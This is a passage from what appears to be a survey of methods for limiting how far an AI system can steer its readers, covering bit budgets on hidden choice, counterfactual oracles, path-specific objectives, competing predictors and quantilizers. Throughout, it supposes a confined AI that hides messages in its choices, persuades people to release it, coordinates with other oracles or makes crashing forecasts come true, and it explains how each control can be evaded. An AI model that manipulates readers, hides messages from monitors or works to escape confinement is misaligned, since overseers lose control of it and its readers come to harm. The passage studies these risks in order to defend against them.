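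Suppose a water company wants to link ten villages. It gives the system the cost of a pipe between each pair of villages and asks for nine pipes that connect them all. There are 100 million such networks. The number of bits the choice can carry is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options, which is how many times 1 must be doubled to reach that number. Here it is about 26.6.

### Proof that only one answer is right

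Dalrymple starts with the easiest case, in which the system has to prove that its answer is the only correct one. The water company could ask for the cheapest network. If no two sets of nine pipes cost the same, only one network is the cheapest.

A short program can check such a claim if every pipe has a different price. There are 45 possible pipes between the ten villages, and the network uses nine of them. Adding any of the other 36 would create a loop. If the added pipe is always the most expensive one in its loop, no other network is as cheap. So the program needs to check only 36 loops, however long the system searched for its answer.

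Ammann points out that the system can then only give the one correct answer or decline to answer. Its choice carries at most one bit of information, as with the theorem checker, but here the company gets a plan it can build.

This approach has drawbacks for the company. It has to supply the prices itself, because a system that estimated them could make the network it favours look cheapest. The cheapest network also has no spare pipes, so one burst would cut off at least one village. The company may be willing to pay for a spare, but unless it states exactly how much a spare is worth, there will again be several reasonable networks to choose from.

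Many requests are much harder to specify than this one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that people know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they might want from a powerful AI system. Machines have become much better at finding proofs since then, but somebody still has to write down what they should prove. Specifying a unique design also takes more than specifying a correct one, because the specification has to settle every preference that could separate two good designs.

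### One way to write each answer

Even a unique network can be written down in many ways without changing where the pipes go. The system could list the nine pipes in any of 362,880 orders, which gives it about 18.5 bits of choice. It could also name the two ends of each pipe in either order, which adds 9 bits.

Dalrymple proposes converting equivalent answers to one standard form. A simple program outside the AI system could sort the pipes by price and put the two village names in alphabetical order. Every version of the list would then become the same text, and the 27.5 bits would disappear.

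This is easy for a list of pipes because anyone can tell when two lists describe the same network. It is much harder for the software that runs the pumps, since no general method can decide whether two programs always behave the same way. For such cases, Dalrymple suggests keeping the solution in a box where users can't see it. Users can only query the solution, for example by requesting the next action, and they must first prove that all equivalent solutions would give the same reply.

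An operator could ask the boxed program which pump to run when the tank is half full, but not for its source code, because two programs that run the pumps identically may have quite different code. He would also have trouble repairing the program or explaining to an inspector why it had shut off a village's water.

### Designs that really differ

Most practical problems have many acceptable solutions that behave differently. For these problems, Dalrymple would prove an upper limit on the logarithm of the number of solutions, counting as one any that behave the same way.

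Suppose the company accepts any network within 5 per cent of the lowest price, and eight networks qualify. The system's choice among them can carry up to 3 bits of information. If the system may also decline, it has nine options, or about 3.2 bits. The verifier only needs to know that no more than eight networks qualify, not which ones they are.

A bolt that could go in any of sixteen places on a bridge allows 4 bits of hidden choice, so a hundred such bolts, placed independently, would allow 400. Ordinary engineering drawings leave many more than a hundred details unspecified.

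Dalrymple suggested that a limit of perhaps 2 bits a day might be acceptable for messages to people, insecure computers and DNA-making machines. At that rate, the company could accept one of its 3-bit networks every day and a half. Its original request, which allowed any network that connected the villages, would use up more than 13 days' allowance. Two bits a day is 730 bits a year, or about 91 characters at eight bits each.

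Another participant in the discussion doubted that a separate limit was necessary. The participant argued that a hidden message is useful only if something outside can detect and interpret it, so a gatekeeper should be able to detect it too. But a gatekeeper doesn't know what an outside reader knows, and a new code may be obvious only to its intended recipient. A proven limit on the number of designs avoids this problem because it applies to every possible code.

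### A limit on bias

When a specification leaves too many details open, counting designs no longer gives a useful limit. Dalrymple's last measure allows the system many designs but requires it to choose among them almost without bias. The GFlowNet training he had hoped to test is meant to do this. The system would use random numbers from a certified outside source, so it couldn't pick the numbers itself.

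The measure of bias is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It compares the probability p that the system gives to each design with the probability q that an unbiased choice would give it:

D = Σ p log₂(p / q),

where Σ means adding up the results for all the designs. With eight networks, q is 1/8 for each. A system that also picks each network one time in eight has a divergence of 0. If it always picks the same one, D = log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If it picks a favourite half the time and divides the other half equally among the remaining seven, D is about 0.6 bits. Dalrymple hoped to prove an upper limit on this number, or at least to estimate it with a known margin of error, but he said he hadn't worked out all the details.

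A low divergence doesn't rule out a strong bias on rare occasions, because D is an average. Suppose 2²⁰ designs (about a million) are acceptable. A system that picks one favourite 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise chooses at random, has a divergence of only 0.12 bits. But the favourite is about 10,000 times as likely as it would be under an unbiased choice, which is dangerous if that design is the one that would hurt people.

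One commenter replied to Dalrymple that removing the bias entirely would take too much computing. The commenter expected the computing time to grow with log(1/ε), where ε is the amount of information that still leaks, and thought designers might in practice get the leak down to about one bit per sentence. A document of 1,000 sentences would then leak 1,000 bits. That is far too little for a hidden message of a gigabyte (8 billion bits) but enough for a short one, and it would use up 500 days of Dalrymple's suggested allowance.

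The commenter's own formula supports a more hopeful view, because log(1/ε) grows slowly as ε shrinks. Cutting the leak from a tenth of a bit per sentence to a thousandth would only triple the logarithm, and the whole document would then leak 1 bit. Only a leak of exactly zero would be impossible. But the formula was a guess about a method nobody had yet worked out, so it doesn't settle how much the method would require.

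### The assumption that people are safe below N bits

All of these measures limit what the system can send. Any conclusion about the recipient also requires a link between the number of bits and their effect on people. When a critic asked Ammann how to produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, another commenter proposed the simplest possible one, that people are psychologically safe from any attack of fewer than N bits. Under this assumption, if each use of the system conveys at most one bit, people may use it about N times.

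This design needs no theory of how people think, and it is plausible for very small N, since it is hard to see how one "yes" on an unimportant question could drive anybody insane. But the commenter admitted that nobody knows a good value for N. A participant in *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a forum discussion about confining a superintelligent system, guesses how many bits would be too few to persuade someone to release the system, then immediately adds that they might be enough.

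The commenter who proposed the N-bit limit suggested using the first few bits to find a higher limit that is still safe. This is circular if it means asking the confined system, which would have a reason to exaggerate the safe limit if it wanted more influence. Experiments would be better evidence, and short messages are much easier to test. If each message needs its own trial of 3,000 people, testing all eight 3-bit messages would take 24,000 people. Testing all 10-bit messages would take about 3 million, and all 20-bit messages about 3 billion.

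Testing every possible message would not be enough, because a short message gets most of its meaning from the question. "Yes" means something different to a man who asked whether it will rain than to a man who asked whether his wife is having an affair. The testers would have to include the questions too, and the number of possible questions isn't limited the way the number of messages is.

The commenter thought that 1,000 hostile bits in a minute would be more dangerous than the same number spread over a year, so N would need different values for different periods. A yearly limit of 730 bits, for example, would not by itself stop a system from sending all 730 in one afternoon. People also remember what they read, so one year's messages can still affect them after the limit resets.

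With several AI systems, each could perhaps have its own allowance of N bits, but only if someone could prove that the systems can't coordinate. Otherwise ten systems that each stay under the limit could together send nearly 10N bits.

The count of bits has to include every route by which information reaches a person, such as the timing of the answers or the energy used on each question. Researchers who inspect the AI's internal workings for safety are readers too, and what they see may contain far more bits than the answer does.

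The physical environment can also affect people's minds, without any messages. The commenter noted that drugs and diseases affect human psychology, so the environment's safety needs its own proof. If the water company's specification allowed lead pipes, the water could damage the villagers' brains even though none of them had seen the plan.

### Harm from a few bits

A reader who is safe from psychological attack can still do great harm because of one wrong bit. If an engineer asks whether a cracked dam will hold overnight and gets a false "yes", she may sensibly decide not to evacuate the valley below it.

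The eight water networks carry a similar danger. Suppose one of them crosses an old landfill, where chemicals could get into the pipes, and the company forgot to exclude that site. An unbiased choice would pick that network one time in eight. A hostile system with 3 bits of hidden choice could pick it every time. A limit on bits restricts how reliably the system can pick the worst permitted design, but not how bad that design is. The company would be better protected if it found the landfill and excluded it in the specification, because then even a hostile system couldn't choose that network.

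A limit on each answer also doesn't restrict what people can get from many answers, since they can rebuild any text one bit at a time, as in Christiano's scheme for proofs. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, takes 16,000 questions, or about 22 years at two questions a day. But 8,000 people who each have their own allowance of two questions a day can finish the page in a day by sharing the answers. The limit therefore has to cover all of the system's users together, and somebody has to enforce it.

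The rebuilt text is most dangerous if the questions that produce its bits have no provable answers. If users ask for the next bit of the system's advice on running a country, the system chooses every answer, and the text might be as persuasive as if it had arrived all at once.

### Proof-carrying output

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes *proof-carrying output*, in which an AI system returns an answer together with a proof that a machine can check. The proofs are meant to make answers more reliable, and the design doesn't try to limit the choice among correct ones. A named authority, such as a tax office, first publishes a rule φ. A program can always work out whether the signed inputs x and the system's answer y satisfy the rule. If they do, φ(x, y) = 1 and the answer is compliant.

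For example, x might be a shopkeeper's accounts and y her tax bill. A proof of compliance shows that the bill follows from the accounts under the published tax rules, but not that the accounts are genuine or that the authority wrote the rules correctly. Avni and colleagues put both problems outside the scope of their framework.

Their main contribution to security is a record. Before the shopkeeper acts on the answer, she commits cryptographically to the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the version of the checking software and the time. The commitment goes into a ledger that people can add to but not alter. She can't later substitute a different answer, and the entry doesn't reveal its contents until an audit. Avni and colleagues list two more properties of the ledger, the order of events and the correctness of the audit. Together, the four properties prevent her from later denying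 that she relied on that answer.

None of the four properties concerns how an answer affects its reader. The framework also does not cover free-form prose. If the tax bill came with a paragraph urging the shopkeeper to close her business, the proof would cover only the bill.

Here too, proving that an output is correct does not prove that it is the only correct one. A set of accounts normally leads to one tax bill, so a system that has to prove compliance has little choice about the figure. Avni and colleagues also apply the method to recommendations and self-driving cars. Many products might satisfy a published recommendation rule, so a system could recommend whichever one it preferred and still prove every time that it had complied.

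The ledger might still help limit how much hidden choice accumulates. If it recorded how many compliant answers the system could have given each time, an auditor could add up the bits of choice over a year. Someone would have to prove those counts, which is often harder than proving that one answer complies.

### Contracts that leave the agent free to choose

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a related framework that deliberately leaves the AI system a wide choice. It lets people hire an AI agent that they can't inspect. The two sides agree on formal conditions, and a gatekeeper called the Airlock carries out each action only if the agent proves that the action preserves those conditions.

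In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The rating then comes back as 5, so the agent has to book a different hotel.

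Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the agreed conditions hold at every moment of the contract, even if the agent is hostile. The guarantee applies to the real world under three further assumptions, none of which is about the agent's motives. The Airlock's records must continue to describe the world correctly, the conditions must be sufficient for the protection the family wants, and the agent must have no way to act except through the Airlock.

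The agent can still choose freely among permitted actions. If eight hotels qualified for each of the three nights and every combination fitted the budget, it could choose among 512 itineraries, which is 9 bits of choice. If the Belvedere had a rating of 7, the agent could send every family there and prove that each booking respected the contract. This would be a small loss for most families, and the freedom lets the agent respond to cancellations and changing prices. The same freedom would be a more serious weakness if the agent were choosing what people read.

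The hotel ratings raise the problem of persuasion again, this time with an AI model as the target. No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the family and the agency appoint a model to judge it from photographs and reviews, and the contract treats its rating as the truth. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a hotel could write its description to win a high rating without being a desirable place to stay. They suggest testing the judge on misleading examples and limiting repeated requests for a better score. These precautions have to be tested by experiment, because the proof that a hotel has a rating of 7 is still valid if the judge was fooled.

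## Answers scored only when nobody reads them

A limit on bits restricts how far an AI system can steer its readers, but it also restricts how much information the system can give them. Other designs allow messages of any length and try to remove the system's incentive to steer by scoring it so that nothing a reader does after seeing the answer can raise that score.

Forecasts show why a system might have such a reason. Suppose a share will cost £100 next month if nobody reads a forecast. If an oracle publishes a forecast of £80, investors sell and the price falls to £80. If it publishes £100, they keep their shares and the price stays at £100. Both forecasts are self-fulfilling. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls such forecasts "performatively stable", because they are still correct after people act on them. An oracle scored on accuracy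 gets full marks for either one, so the score gives it no reason to avoid the crash.

The forecast that causes the crash may even score better. If the price would settle at exactly £80 after the crash, but would otherwise vary by a few pounds around £100, the lower forecast would be more accurate on average. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the extreme example that dead people are much more predictable than living ones.

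### Erasing a few answers at random

Armstrong and O'Rourke begin by assuming, pessimistically, that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one of its possible messages would lead to its release, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. Always shutting the oracle down before anyone saw its answer would remove its incentive to send such a message, but also its incentive to give a useful answer.

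In their counterfactual oracle, a random device hides a small share of the answers, say one in a hundred. Nobody ever reads a hidden answer. An automatic system records it, waits to see what happens and scores it. In the other ninety-nine cases the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o).

Here F is the quantity people asked about, such as the share price, and o is the oracle's answer. I_E is 1 if the device erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, which means the oracle gets the best average score by answering with the expected value of F. One such rule is the negative squared error, −(F − o)².

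The oracle's expected reward is the probability of erasure times its average score in the erased cases. In those cases nobody has read o, so o can't have changed F:

E(F | E, o) = E(F | E).

The best answer is therefore E(F | E), the value to expect if nobody reads the answer.

With a one in a hundred chance of erasure, a forecast of £100 has an expected reward of 0, and a forecast of £80 has an expected reward of 0.01 × −(100 − 80)² = −4. The £80 forecast would still push the price down if people read it, but then the reward is zero whatever the price does. For the same reason, a message that persuaded its readers to release the oracle would earn the oracle no reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in one copy, and the reward depends only on the other.

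The design doesn't require a model of the reader, so it avoids the main obstacle to proving anything about the effects an answer has through its readers. But it does require that the answer can't influence the random device and that nothing can fool the automatic scoring system.

### Forecasts for a world without readers

The oracle's answer may stop being true once somebody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, using only erased answers, to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network's error on erased answers fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For a company that would have earned 6, it forecast 6, and the company then earned 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, because 4.2 + 6.3 =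 10.5, but the counterfactual score doesn't reward it.

The experiment shows that this reward can teach a simple network the intended answer. It doesn't test manipulation, because the network could output only a number and was far too simple to plan.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that an answer scored only when nobody reads it "describes the wrong world". The forecast is made on the assumption that nobody reads it, so anyone who does read it knows that the assumption is false. An investor who wants to know next year's profit has good reason to complain about such a forecast.

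A mayor deciding whether to evacuate a valley before a flood needs to know what would happen if nobody read the oracle's forecast. If the oracle forecasts 200 deaths in that case, and she evacuates the valley and nobody dies, the forecast was useful even though the deaths it predicted didn't happen.

The device also erases about one flood warning in a hundred, leaving the valley with no warning from the oracle. The operators can't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this and forecast what would happen after people read the second oracle's answer. Similarly, an oracle asked whether a treatment works has a reason to answer correctly only if doctors test the treatment when the device erases the answer. Learning is also slow, because at one erasure in a hundred, it takes a hundred thousand questions to get a thousand scored answers.

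### Choosing from a list of safe answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, is scored on answers that people do read. It may choose only from a fixed list, and the designers include an answer only if they are confident it can't lead to the oracle's release. They could write the list by hand, or estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow everything shorter.

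Suppose the oracle must pick, from a list of five companies, the one whose shares will do best next week. It gets 1 if its choice comes first, 0.75 if second, and so on down to 0. This score still gives the oracle an incentive to make its forecast come true. If investors rush to buy whatever it names, it can pick almost any company and be right. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle said nothing. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

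The oracle can still help with some decisions that change the outcome. For example, a foundation deciding which research project deserves funding could fund both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Judges could use their own opinion of what counts as better, so nobody has to write a formula for good research.

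The reward must depend only on the current answer. Otherwise the oracle could spread a dangerous message over several harmless answers, and two oracles could do the same if their rewards depended on a combined answer. The operators can prevent this by checking and rewarding the first half of an answer before asking for the second, but not every answer has halves that people can check separately.

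This design relies on the list for its safety, so it depends on somebody's judgement about readers, as the bit budgets did. The counterfactual oracle doesn't need that judgement, but it can't predict what will happen after people read its answer.

### Erasure inside a model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a counterfactual oracle that never has to hide a real answer. The system first learns a model of the world from its observations. It then changes the model so that the people in it always see a blank screen, works out which answer would best predict what happens in that changed model, and displays that answer on the real screen. The mayor therefore gets every flood warning, and each one still describes what would happen without the warning.

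This makes the learning problem harder, because the system has to predict how people behave in front of a blank screen and nobody in its records has ever seen one. Randomly erasing some answers would supply the missing examples. Holtman suggests that a more sophisticated system could look for occasions when the screen showed the answer to an unrelated question. A forecast of wheat prices is as uninformative as a blank screen to someone worried about a flood.

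This substitute works less well once people rely on the oracle. A town that has received a flood forecast every morning for ten years may panic on the first morning without one, and past forecasts of wheat prices wouldn't reveal that.

Holtman regards each design as one step in reducing risk and doesn't claim that the method removes every unwanted incentive. In his experience, soon after he removes one failure, he notices less likely ones and incentives that arise indirectly.

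### A news recommender that ignores its effect on taste

A news app can't be scored only when nobody reads its articles, because its score comes from readers' clicks. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows how to score an action by only some of its effects. The app's choice of articles can raise clicks directly, by matching what a reader already likes, or indirectly, by changing what she likes. A path-specific objective gives the app credit only for the direct effect.

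Suppose the app shows a woman 100 articles a week for two weeks. A mixed selection gets 50 clicks each week and doesn't change her tastes. A selection of angry political articles gets 40 clicks in the first week, but it gives her a taste for anger, so it gets 80 in the second. Ordinary scoring ranks the angry articles higher, by 120 clicks to 100.

The path-specific score is the number of clicks each selection gets in a simulation where her tastes develop as they would have under some default selection that the app doesn't control. Under those tastes, the angry articles get 40 clicks in the second week as well, for a total of 80, so the mixed selection scores higher.

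The designers have to choose the default. The most principled choice is to simulate how her tastes would change under a recommender they trust. They could also assume a simple rule for how tastes normally change, or assume hers stay as they are today. A poor estimate makes the score less accurate, but it still removes the incentive to change her tastes, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on what the app shows her.

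Farquhar and colleagues call something "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Tastes and political beliefs are examples. With this method, nobody has to write down which political beliefs a reader ought to have, a question that made chatbots hard to specify. Someone still has to decide what is delicate and draw a diagram of what affects what. Experiments alone generally can't determine effects that unfold over several steps, so the designers also need a simulation or further assumptions about the reader.

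### Drift without an incentive

A small change to the example shows that an app using this method can still change a user's tastes. Suppose the woman already likes angry articles, so they get 60 clicks in the first week. Under her default tastes they would get 60 in the second week too, so their path-specific score is 120, compared with 100 for the mixed selection. The app shows her the angry articles because she likes them now, but they still make her angrier, and she clicks on 85 in the second week.

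Farquhar and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. They assumed that users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and they periodically replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best. Path-specific scoring slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' tastes, without much loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift.

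They conclude that the method is safe only if the delicate thing is also stable, meaning that side effects nobody is aiming for are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people hear from many sides and can think for themselves. But they offer no way to prove this, and they say stability is a matter of degree.

The method also lets a system exploit changes that have already happened. In a second simulation, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. The path-specific agent takes the long way round and earns 1. But if it pushes the person in by accident, it takes the short path, because nobody is blocking it any more. That is reasonable here, but a news app that behaved the same way would keep adjusting to tastes it had changed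 by accident.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) directly address how recommenders change people's tastes. Before anyone deploys a new recommender, they use a model trained on people's past clicks to predict how it would change those people's tastes. They then compare the prediction with "safe shifts", changes the designers are willing to trust. One candidate is how tastes would change if the app chose articles at random, which approximates having no recommender.

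Distance is measured by how much engagement depends on the changed tastes. In the second week the angry articles get 85 clicks, but they would have got 60 if the woman's tastes had changed only in the safe way, so the gap is 25. Subtracting the gap once leaves the angry articles with 120 clicks in total, which still beats the mixed selection, but subtracting it twice leaves 95, which does not. The outcome therefore depends on how heavily the designer weighs the change.

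Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. By their measure, a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement did 35 per cent worse than a short-sighted one built only to satisfy current tastes. The short-sighted one did 40 per cent worse than a recommender with the penalty, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained to do well on that measure. The short-sighted recommender's result matters more here, because it changed users' tastes despite having no incentive to do so for later gain.

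Like the side-effect penalty Dalrymple suggested, this one applies even to changes that people would welcome, such as discovering a love of opera. Carroll and colleagues accept this and describe their list of safe shifts as cautious and incomplete. The penalty also depends on the accuracy of the model's predictions, so it doesn't give a proven limit on how far anyone's tastes can shift.

### True forecasts and tied answers

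The counterfactual oracle's answers can also have effects that it has no incentive to cause. Suppose depositors ask it how likely their bank is to fail this year, and it answers 5 per cent, which is correct if nobody reads the answer. They had assumed the risk was zero, so they withdraw their money and the bank fails. The oracle's guarantee still held, because it answered truthfully and gained nothing from the failure.

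The score also leaves some choices open. If two companies are equally likely to make the largest profit, an oracle asked to name one gets the same expected score for either. A proper scoring rule does pick out a single best number, but an explanation printed beside that number isn't scored. An oracle with even a weak second goal could therefore choose the company or explanation that serves that goal without lowering its expected score.

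Ties are worse for an oracle that tries to predict what will happen after people have read its answer. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her company is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also see the answer. A forecast of 10 per cent would prove correct because it would discourage everyone, but 90 per cent would also prove correct because it would attract enough money and effort. The oracle's choice between them changes the company's prospects, and the founder's question gives it no basis for choosing.

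Heitzig's solution is for the oracle to report a range set by a fixed rule. The oracle starts with the figure that would result if it gave no answer, adds the figure that would result if people read the first one, and repeats this until no new figures appear. In the experiment with fictional companies, this gives 6, then 7.8, then 8.88, and so on towards 10.5. If people's reactions meet a fairly mild condition, the answer is the whole range from 6 to 10.5. Heitzig proves that such an answer always exists and that it shrinks to a single figure when reading it changes nothing.

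The rule leaves the oracle nothing to choose, provided the oracle honestly estimates how people would react to each possible answer. The rule doesn't limit the answer's influence, and Heitzig doesn't want it to, because people consult an oracle to act on what they learn. But a founder who hears "between 10 and 90 per cent" would learn very little.

### What an oracle learns from the past

All these designs assume that the trained system pursues the score its designers wrote down. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes examine what else it might learn. They consider an oracle that learns from historical data, in which none of its own predictions affected an outcome. Many rules would do equally well on such data and give different predictions only after people start to read the answers.

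An oracle could report its own probability estimates, or it could report whatever will get the best expected score. Suppose publishing a forecast of 80 per cent for some event would make its probability 80 per cent, and publishing 30 per cent would make it 30 per cent. The expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the first forecast and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the second. The score-seeking oracle publishes 80 per cent, while the honest one could publish either. Rubi and Johannes think training may favour honesty because it is simpler. Seeking the best score takes extra calculations that bring no benefit on past data. But they know of no training method that would ensure an oracle ignores the consequences of its answers.

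Counterfactual training doesn't fully solve this. An oracle that came to care about its total score over many questions could distort the answers people read so that they would ask it easier questions later. Hidden answers can also leak. People who get no reply will probably rephrase the question and try again. If the oracle answers the second time, the automatic system will score the first answer against what happened after people read a forecast.

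With two oracles, the original problem can return in full. Suppose two companies each run a counterfactual oracle to forecast the same share price. Each oracle forecasts what the price will be if investors read the other's forecast but not its own. If one publishes £80, the price will be £80 even when the device hides the other's forecast, so the other's best forecast is also £80. This works in both directions, so both can publish £80 and cause the crash, although each would have forecast £100 if it were the only oracle.

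Hudson lists other ways a predictor could come to steer events without being trained to. It might search through possible answers and pick the one with the highest expected score. Competition between companies could also select for steering. If customers keep whichever forecaster was right most often last year, they will favour one that made its forecasts come true, whatever its developers intended.

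### Predictors that compete

Suppose treatment A cures half of all patients and treatment B cures a quarter. A patient asks a predictor about both and takes the one with the better forecast. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If both forecasts are accurate, she takes A and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. If it instead puts A's cure rate at one in five, and still forecasts B accurately, she takes B. Its expected score rises to −0.56, because the result of a treatment that usually fails is easier to predict, but her chance of a cure falls by half. Hudson proposes removing this incentive to misreport by making two or more predictors compete.

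Under Hudson's rule, each of two predictors gets its own score minus the other's. An easier question raises both scores equally, so neither gains by pushing the patient towards B. The patient also agrees to believe the more favourable forecast for each treatment. If one predictor understates A, the other can tell the truth, and she then takes A. The honest predictor outscores the other by about 0.22 points. Hudson proves that if both predictors know the true probabilities, and neither could do better by changing its forecasts, she ends up with the better treatment.

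In a toy environment, predictors with this score didn't learn to manipulate the choice. Hudson also tested the score on predictors that had already learned to manipulate. Competition removed the manipulation faster and more completely than removing the incentive alone did, so a system can keep steering people after its incentive to do so is gone.

Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed a test in which a human chess player receives advice from a program much stronger than she is, without knowing whether the program is meant to help her win or make her lose. They thought such advisers could also partly test counterfactual oracles. Chess suits this because a strong program can check how bad each piece of advice was, but an adviser that can't deceive a player into losing might still deceive someone in a conversation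 about money.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the whole of training. The predictor learns from a fixed body of data, and nothing that happens after people read its answers may affect that training run. Developers cannot even choose between two versions by checking which one's published forecasts came true, though they may include those outcomes as ordinary observations when they train a later version.

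Bengio and colleagues also bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway. This probability is at most c × r. Here r is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training objective about equally well, before training favours any of them, and c is the most by which training can multiply that share. If r were one in a billion and c were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

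They argue that r is tiny because the harms they have in mind would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which few predictors would do by chance. They expect c to be small because training never rewards an answer for its consequences. Both estimates rest on argument rather than measurement, and the bound depends heavily on c. A predictor that had acquired a hidden goal would make exactly such coordinated errors, so the bound is reassuring only if training seldom produces hidden goals by accident.

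The guarantee does not cover harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse by people, or the combined behaviour of several predictors. A true answer could still cause the depositors' bank to fail. For such cases, Bengio and colleagues add a guardrail that withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that publishing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much compared with staying silent. That estimate depends on predicting what the depositors will do. Withholding the answer could also alarm them, as a blocked answer about a drug could alarm a patient.

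## Answers drawn at random from trusted or acceptable ones

A guardrail that withholds dangerous answers has to predict how readers will react to them. A guarantee doesn't need that prediction if it only compares the AI system with a source people already trust. This is the strongest reply to the claim that guarantees cannot cover how readers react.

### The best hundredth of the trusted answers

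Suppose a charity's advisers answer letters from people in debt. For each letter, the reference distribution P gives every possible reply y the probability that an adviser would send it. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to improve on such a distribution without departing far from it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that her *quantilizer* ranks the possible actions by how well they should serve its goal and picks one at random from the top few per cent.

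If advisers might send any of 10,000 replies to a letter, all equally likely, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes the hundred replies that it expects to clear the most debt and sends one of them at random. Each of the hundred now has a probability of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, and the other replies have none. In general, no reply is more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the quantilizer's distribution Q satisfies

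Q(y) ≤ P(y) / q for every reply y.

Now let E be any later event, such as the reader taking out a ruinous loan. Then

Pr(E under Q) = Σ Q(y) Pr(E | y) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(y) Pr(E | y) = Pr(E under P) / q.

The reader enters the calculation only through Pr(E | y), the probability that event E happens if she reads answer y. This probability is the same on both sides, so nobody needs to know its value. E could be the reader forming a belief, a quarrel with her sister, or a bankruptcy in another town.

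If the advisers' replies lead to a ruinous loan once in a million letters, the quantilizer's replies do so at most once in 10,000. The risk reaches that limit only if all the harmful replies are in the top hundredth. This could happen if the quantilizer scores replies only by debts cleared this month, because a reply that talks the reader into a bigger loan might then rank very well. If the harmful replies rank badly, the quantilizer is safer than the advisers.

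*When to use quantilization* explains that once people limit how much more likely any action may become, no method achieves a higher expected score than quantilizing. A program that always sent the top reply would have no useful limit of this kind.

The reference also limits how good the answers can be. If advisers write a brilliant reply once in a thousand letters, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 sends one at most a tenth of the time. For a problem that people almost never solve, such as the Riemann Hypothesis, nearly all of the top hundredth of attempts would still be failures.

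### The same limit in bits

This bound is closely related to the limits on hidden choice in an engineering design. Suppose a system can choose freely among 2ⁿ replies that the advisers would send equally often. It can pick one that the advisers would send with probability 1/2ⁿ and send it every time, which makes that reply 2ⁿ times as likely. An n-bit choice therefore corresponds to a factor of 2ⁿ, and a factor of 100 to about 6.6 bits. The water company's eight networks allowed a factor of 8.

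A quantilizer's limit applies to every single reply, so it is stricter than a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is only an average.

The charity can get the same bound even if it doesn't trust the system to draw replies at random. It could ask advisers for 100 independent replies to each letter and let the system choose one. The system can send a reply y only if it is among the 100, which has a probability of at most 100 times P(y). But the charity would have to pay for 100 replies for each one it sends.

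### Conversations and crowds

The bound weakens quickly if harm depends on a whole conversation. Suppose that in one conversation in a million, an adviser's three messages would convince a reader that her family was stealing from her. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make each message 100 times as likely, given the conversation so far, so it could make the whole exchange 100³, or a million, times as likely. The upper bound on the probability of this harm is then 1, which holds for any event. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

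The charity could share a single factor of 100 among all the messages. With three messages, each could become about 4.6 times as likely, so the quantilizer would pick from the best 22 per cent of replies. With twenty, it would pick from the best 79 per cent. The guarantee would be as strong as before, but with twenty messages the system would do little more than leave out the worst fifth of the advisers' replies.

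*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to Markov decision processes (MDPs), a standard model of decisions made one after another. It assumes cost independence, which roughly means that each decision does its harm separately. If each of three messages has a one in a million chance of giving a wrong phone number, whatever the others contain, the quantilizer's expected number of wrong phone numbers is at most 3 in 10,000. The post also shows that a computer can find the best policy of this kind about as easily as an ordinary optimal one. But the assumption fails if, for example, a parent receives thirty accurate reports of vaccine side effects and is harmed only by reading all of them.

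Messages to different people can combine in the same way. If a million readers each get one reply, and each reply can harm only its reader, the expected number of people harmed rises from one to at most 100. But if a lender collapses only when thousands of readers stop paying at once, the factors for those readers multiply together, and the bound soon becomes useless.

### What the bound assumes

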